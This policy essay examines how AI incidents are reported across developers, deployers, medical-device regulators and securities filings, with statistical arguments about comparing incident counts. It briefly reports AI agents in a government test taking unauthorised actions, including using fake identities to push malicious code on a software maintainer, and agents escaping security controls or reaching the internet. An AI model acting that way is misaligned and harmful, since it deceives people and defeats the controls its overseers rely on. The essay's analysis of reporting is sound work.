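The incidents of 2026 show that where an AI system fails affects who can report it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents involving AI agents. In the main cases, the agents were in training or under evaluation, so there was no customer to complain. Outside testers found some failures. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. These included using fake identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. Lemieux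 and Abouzeid caution that their record contains only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed.

Companies that publish safety information only when they release a model can leave such failures out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that internal uses not directly linked to a new model, such as continuing research and evaluation, may go unreported. It recommends regular reports instead, which would require a developer to account for what its agents did in March even if it released no model until October.

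### Removing names hides little in a small group

Suppose a state's annual summary mentions, without naming the developer, that an unreleased model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test in spring. Suppose also that half of all developers run such tests, and a third of those were testing an unreleased model at the time. If there are 12 developers, only two fit the description, compared with 200 if there were 1,200.

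When an anonymous incident summary fits only two developers, the innocent one knows that the other was responsible. Journalists and customers can't tell which one it was, so they may suspect both equally. The summary can therefore damage a company that did nothing wrong while giving the responsible one little protection.

For other providers, removing names would hide the company more effectively, but a hospital couldn't then tell whether it owned the faulty device.

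### Why three incidents against one proves little

Naming the companies would create a different problem if readers used the counts to rank them. If two developers are equally safe and their systems get equal use, each incident is equally likely to happen at either one. Four independent incidents in a year would then have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely outcomes.

| Incidents at A and B | Number of outcomes |
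|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 |

Ten of the 16 outcomes are at least as uneven as three to one:

**(1 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 10 / 16 = 62.5%**

A customer who sees three incidents at one developer and one at the other therefore has almost no reason to prefer the second. If both developers had the same underlying incident rate, four incidents would be more likely to split three to one, in either direction, than evenly.

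A three-to-one ratio of incidents between the two developers would be more informative if the counts were larger. With eight incidents in total, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two about 29% of the time, compared with about 8% for 12 to 4 and 4% for 15 to 5. At four incidents a year, reaching 20 would take five years, and by then both developers would have replaced the models that caused the early incidents.

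Comparing more developers makes a false ranking more likely. If ten equally safe developers average one incident a year each, there is about a 57% chance that at least one will report three or more in a given year, while three or four will typically report none. A newspaper could publish a table of the "safest" and "most dangerous" developers even though their records differed only by chance.

Counting near misses would provide more data, but the developer with the best monitoring might appear the most dangerous. A regulator would learn more by investigating each incident. Investigating a single escape can show that a company had switched off its monitoring, without any comparison to its competitors.

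### The deployer, the provider and the model's developer

Suppose a hospital's triage tool ranks a patient with a serious infection as low priority. The tool runs on one company's software and another company's general-purpose model.

| Company | What it probably knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (deployer) | What happened to the patient and how staff used the ranking | Whether the software or the model had recently changed |
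| Software company (provider) | The software version, its settings and its logs | What happened to the patient |
| Model's developer | Changes to the model and results of its own tests | What the software did with the model's answer, or that anyone came to harm |

If the hospital, the software company and the model's developer each wait for proof that an AI system caused the harm, nobody may report it. The hospital has seen an injury but can't show that the software was at fault. The software company has a log entry that looks like thousands of others. The developer may have seen only a request for text and the model's answer.

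This problem is common because providers often build on other companies' products. Sidhu and colleagues note that partner companies, cloud services and application makers may hold evidence of an incident, and that none of them can see all of it. The cause can also be in how two systems interact. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice because a limit on the number of requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders. The model's developer could test the model thoroughly without finding that fault.

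Many products also share the same model. A Cambridge-led study of 30 prominent AI agents found that almost all those from outside China depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*). A fault in one of those models could affect hundreds of agents, but an analyst would notice the pattern only by combining reports from different providers.

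By the end of 2025, developers had published known security incidents or concerns for just five of the 30 agents. Only four agents, all made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had their own safety documents. These companies control both the model and the product, which makes an agent easier to document, and they also have more staff to do it.

Pustozerova and colleagues explain that under European rules, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will report serious incidents to the AI Office, while other providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities. Officials will have to compare reports across these offices to find a fault that several products share. The law also only requires companies to keep logs for six months. If a hospital takes eight months to notice a pattern of missed diagnoses, the provider may already have deleted the records that would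 explain it.

### What reports on AI medical devices leave out

The US public reporting system for medical devices deals with this split in knowledge by requiring hospitals and importers, as well as manufacturers, to report certain events to the FDA.

Hospital staff are often the first to see a patient come to harm, but they file very few medical device reports. In the United States, manufacturers file 96.5% of these reports and healthcare facilities about 0.5%, according to figures cited by Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2026) in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. They suggest that clinicians may lack time or training, or may not know where to send a report. In Israel, healthcare institutions filed between 3.3% and 8.6% of reports, still a small share but several times the American one.

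Most AI-enabled medical devices have no public reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found reports in the FDA's database for only 52. The study also searched manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries. It found that 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source.

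A hospital that checked both sources would have seen no sign of trouble with half of the recalled devices. The missing reports do not prove that anyone hid a failure. A manufacturer may find a fault in its own tests and recall the device before it hurts a patient, and Ren and colleagues could have missed some reports because they searched by device and company name.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar concentration. All 489 adverse events in its sample came from 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined.

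Even when a report exists, it may not show whether AI contributed to the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and 34.5% contained too little information to tell.

Babic and colleagues' study of 943 such reports found many missing dates and locations. It also found that 73% of the reports on AI devices did not make clear whether the original reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. This matters because a cardiologist and a worried relative may describe the same event very differently.

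One of their cases shows what an investigation can add. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from software that analyses blood flow in the heart, but later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result was wrong. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts rather than the software. The hospital knew about the chest pain, but only HeartFlow had the records to explain the mistake. A count of reports by category would have included the case as an injury linked to an AI device, without showing that a person had made the error.

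Other faults can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 have it. One healthy patient doesn't show that the software is wrong, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. The fault becomes clear only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

A single hospital may have too few cases to make that comparison. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same cancer-detection software, and each sees 200 cancers a year. The software normally misses 10% of them, or 20 at each hospital. After an update it misses 12%, or 24. Chance commonly moves a hospital's total by about four, so no hospital has much reason to complain. But across all 50, the number of missed cancers rises from 1,000 to 1,200, when chance would typically move it by only about 30. The manufacturer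 could detect the problem, but only if the hospitals sent it their patients' final diagnoses.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send regulators a quarterly update if a medical device's training data or the conditions in which customers use it have changed significantly. That would catch some problems that individual reports miss. However, a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started using its software on a different group of patients, so deployers would have to be required to tell the manufacturer.

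Researchers also struggle to identify devices that use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 databases run by regulators around the world. Most of the databases did not mark which devices used AI, and some were closed to the public. The paper compared the resulting view of safety to "driving a car in severe fog".

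For these providers, collecting better reports would help more than publishing more reports of the same quality. If each report gave the software version, the date and whether the AI's output affected the decision, analysts could compare failures before and after an update. They could calculate the rate of reported failures if deployers also reported how often they used each product.

### What companies told investors before 1,901 incidents

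The AI industry's largest companies already produce another public record, their securities filings. Yet in half of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the company's filings never mentioned the type of risk involved. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents recorded in three public databases since 2016. They identified the companies that provided or deployed the AI systems involved and collected 18,229 filings from the 328 registered with the SEC. They sorted both the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, privacy violations and security weaknesses.

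Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings from both before and after the event. The table divides them by whether those filings mentioned the type of risk.

| | Mentioned before the incident | Not mentioned before |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not mentioned afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Company filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, and chance can't explain the gap. A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. With random matching, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. They actually did so for 62% and 1%.

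The most likely explanation is that nobody can easily make the company pay for harm to society. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue its maker, which concerns investors. If a change to a search engine leaves a country with fewer independent news sites, the public is worse off, but few people have a claim against the company. The study measured disclosures rather than costs, so companies may have left out some of these harms even when they were expensive.

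Filings also came to cover more types of risk, but they did not become much more responsive to companies' own incidents. The share of incidents involving an undisclosed risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Only 6% of the risk types that companies added followed a similar incident of their own in the previous year. Most companies added the warnings after ChatGPT's release had made such risks widely known.

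Companies that had only deployed the AI system disclosed the least. They had mentioned the type of risk in their filings in advance for 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided the system. Deployers are often closest to the harm, so investors who read these filings may miss information from the companies best placed to observe it.

The results depend on how strictly one defines a match. If a filing only had to mention one of seven broad risk categories, 42% of the incidents would still count as undisclosed. If any mention of AI harm were enough, 26% would. The incident databases also rely heavily on the press, so they overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies.

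The biggest gap is among unlisted companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was private during the study, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private then but went public in November 2026. If both companies' agents caused people the same harm, only Anthropic might have to tell investors.

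A stock-market listing doesn't guarantee disclosure either, because listed companies have to disclose a loss only if it is important to investors. A $40 million loss would be 20% of annual revenue for a company with $200 million in revenue, but 0.01% for one with $400 billion. Amazon's size may help to explain why it had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of 150 incidents in which its systems injured workers or failed users.

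A rule for AI incidents would therefore need to depend on how an incident affected people, whether or not the company had shareholders who would notice the cost.

### Should smaller companies have to report less?

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the state's law leaves room for experiments because it relies on disclosure and demonstrated risks instead of rigid technical requirements. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks even this law is too burdensome, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

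Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies because much of its cost is fixed. If a company needs $200,000 a year for a lawyer, an incident reviewer and monitoring software, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but 10% for a start-up with $2 million. The start-up might abandon a useful medical product or sell itself to a larger competitor that already has compliance lawyers.

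However, a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A ten-person company could sell 200 hospitals software that ranks patients by urgency, while a much larger company might use AI only to sort invoices. An exemption for companies with low revenue would excuse the smaller company from reporting, even though its product is more dangerous.

Exempting small providers would also hide faults they share. Suppose 200 start-ups build on the same model and each sees one strange failure after an update. No single failure looks important, but an investigator with 200 short reports would quickly trace the problem to the model. If the law exempted all 200 companies, the investigator might have to wait until a large company had the same problem.

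Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small providers without exempting them. A small provider could file a short form with the facts it already has, and the regulator could ask for a full investigation only after serious harm. NHTSA expects a crash report to take about two hours, which even a start-up could manage if it had few incidents. Regulators could also be lenient when small companies report late but honestly, since they have fewer staff to notice that a report is due.

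The case for leniency is much weaker when a small company trains a frontier model. If criminals steal the model, what they can do with it doesn't depend on the company's revenue.

### Which details are too dangerous to publish?

A frontier developer's incident report, like a near-miss report, can help attackers. If it explains exactly how an agent got past a security control, or includes the agent's working attack code, somebody may use that method or code before other companies have fixed the same weakness.

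That is a good reason to withhold technical instructions for a while, but not to withhold the whole event. A company can still name the people or organisations affected, if they agree, and say when the incident began, when staff noticed it and whether there had been earlier warnings. For example, OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack left out early warnings that would have been of little use to an attacker.

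Before passing SB 53, California's legislature dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models in internal use, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The same amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Confidential details can still support accountability if someone independent checks them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers publish basic facts and give fuller accounts to regulators or trusted evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues write that California similarly trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

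*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way for the state to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is persuasive for incidents inside a company, because journalists can rarely discover them without a leak. Inspectors need more power to examine the original records when a law withholds more from the public.

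Other providers mostly need to protect people's privacy. A report that gives a hospital, an exact date and a rare disease could identify a patient even without a name. The public version could give the month, the product, the software version and the type of error, while the regulator kept the full record. Doctors would still learn which product failed, and the regulator could ask the hospital what happened to the patient.
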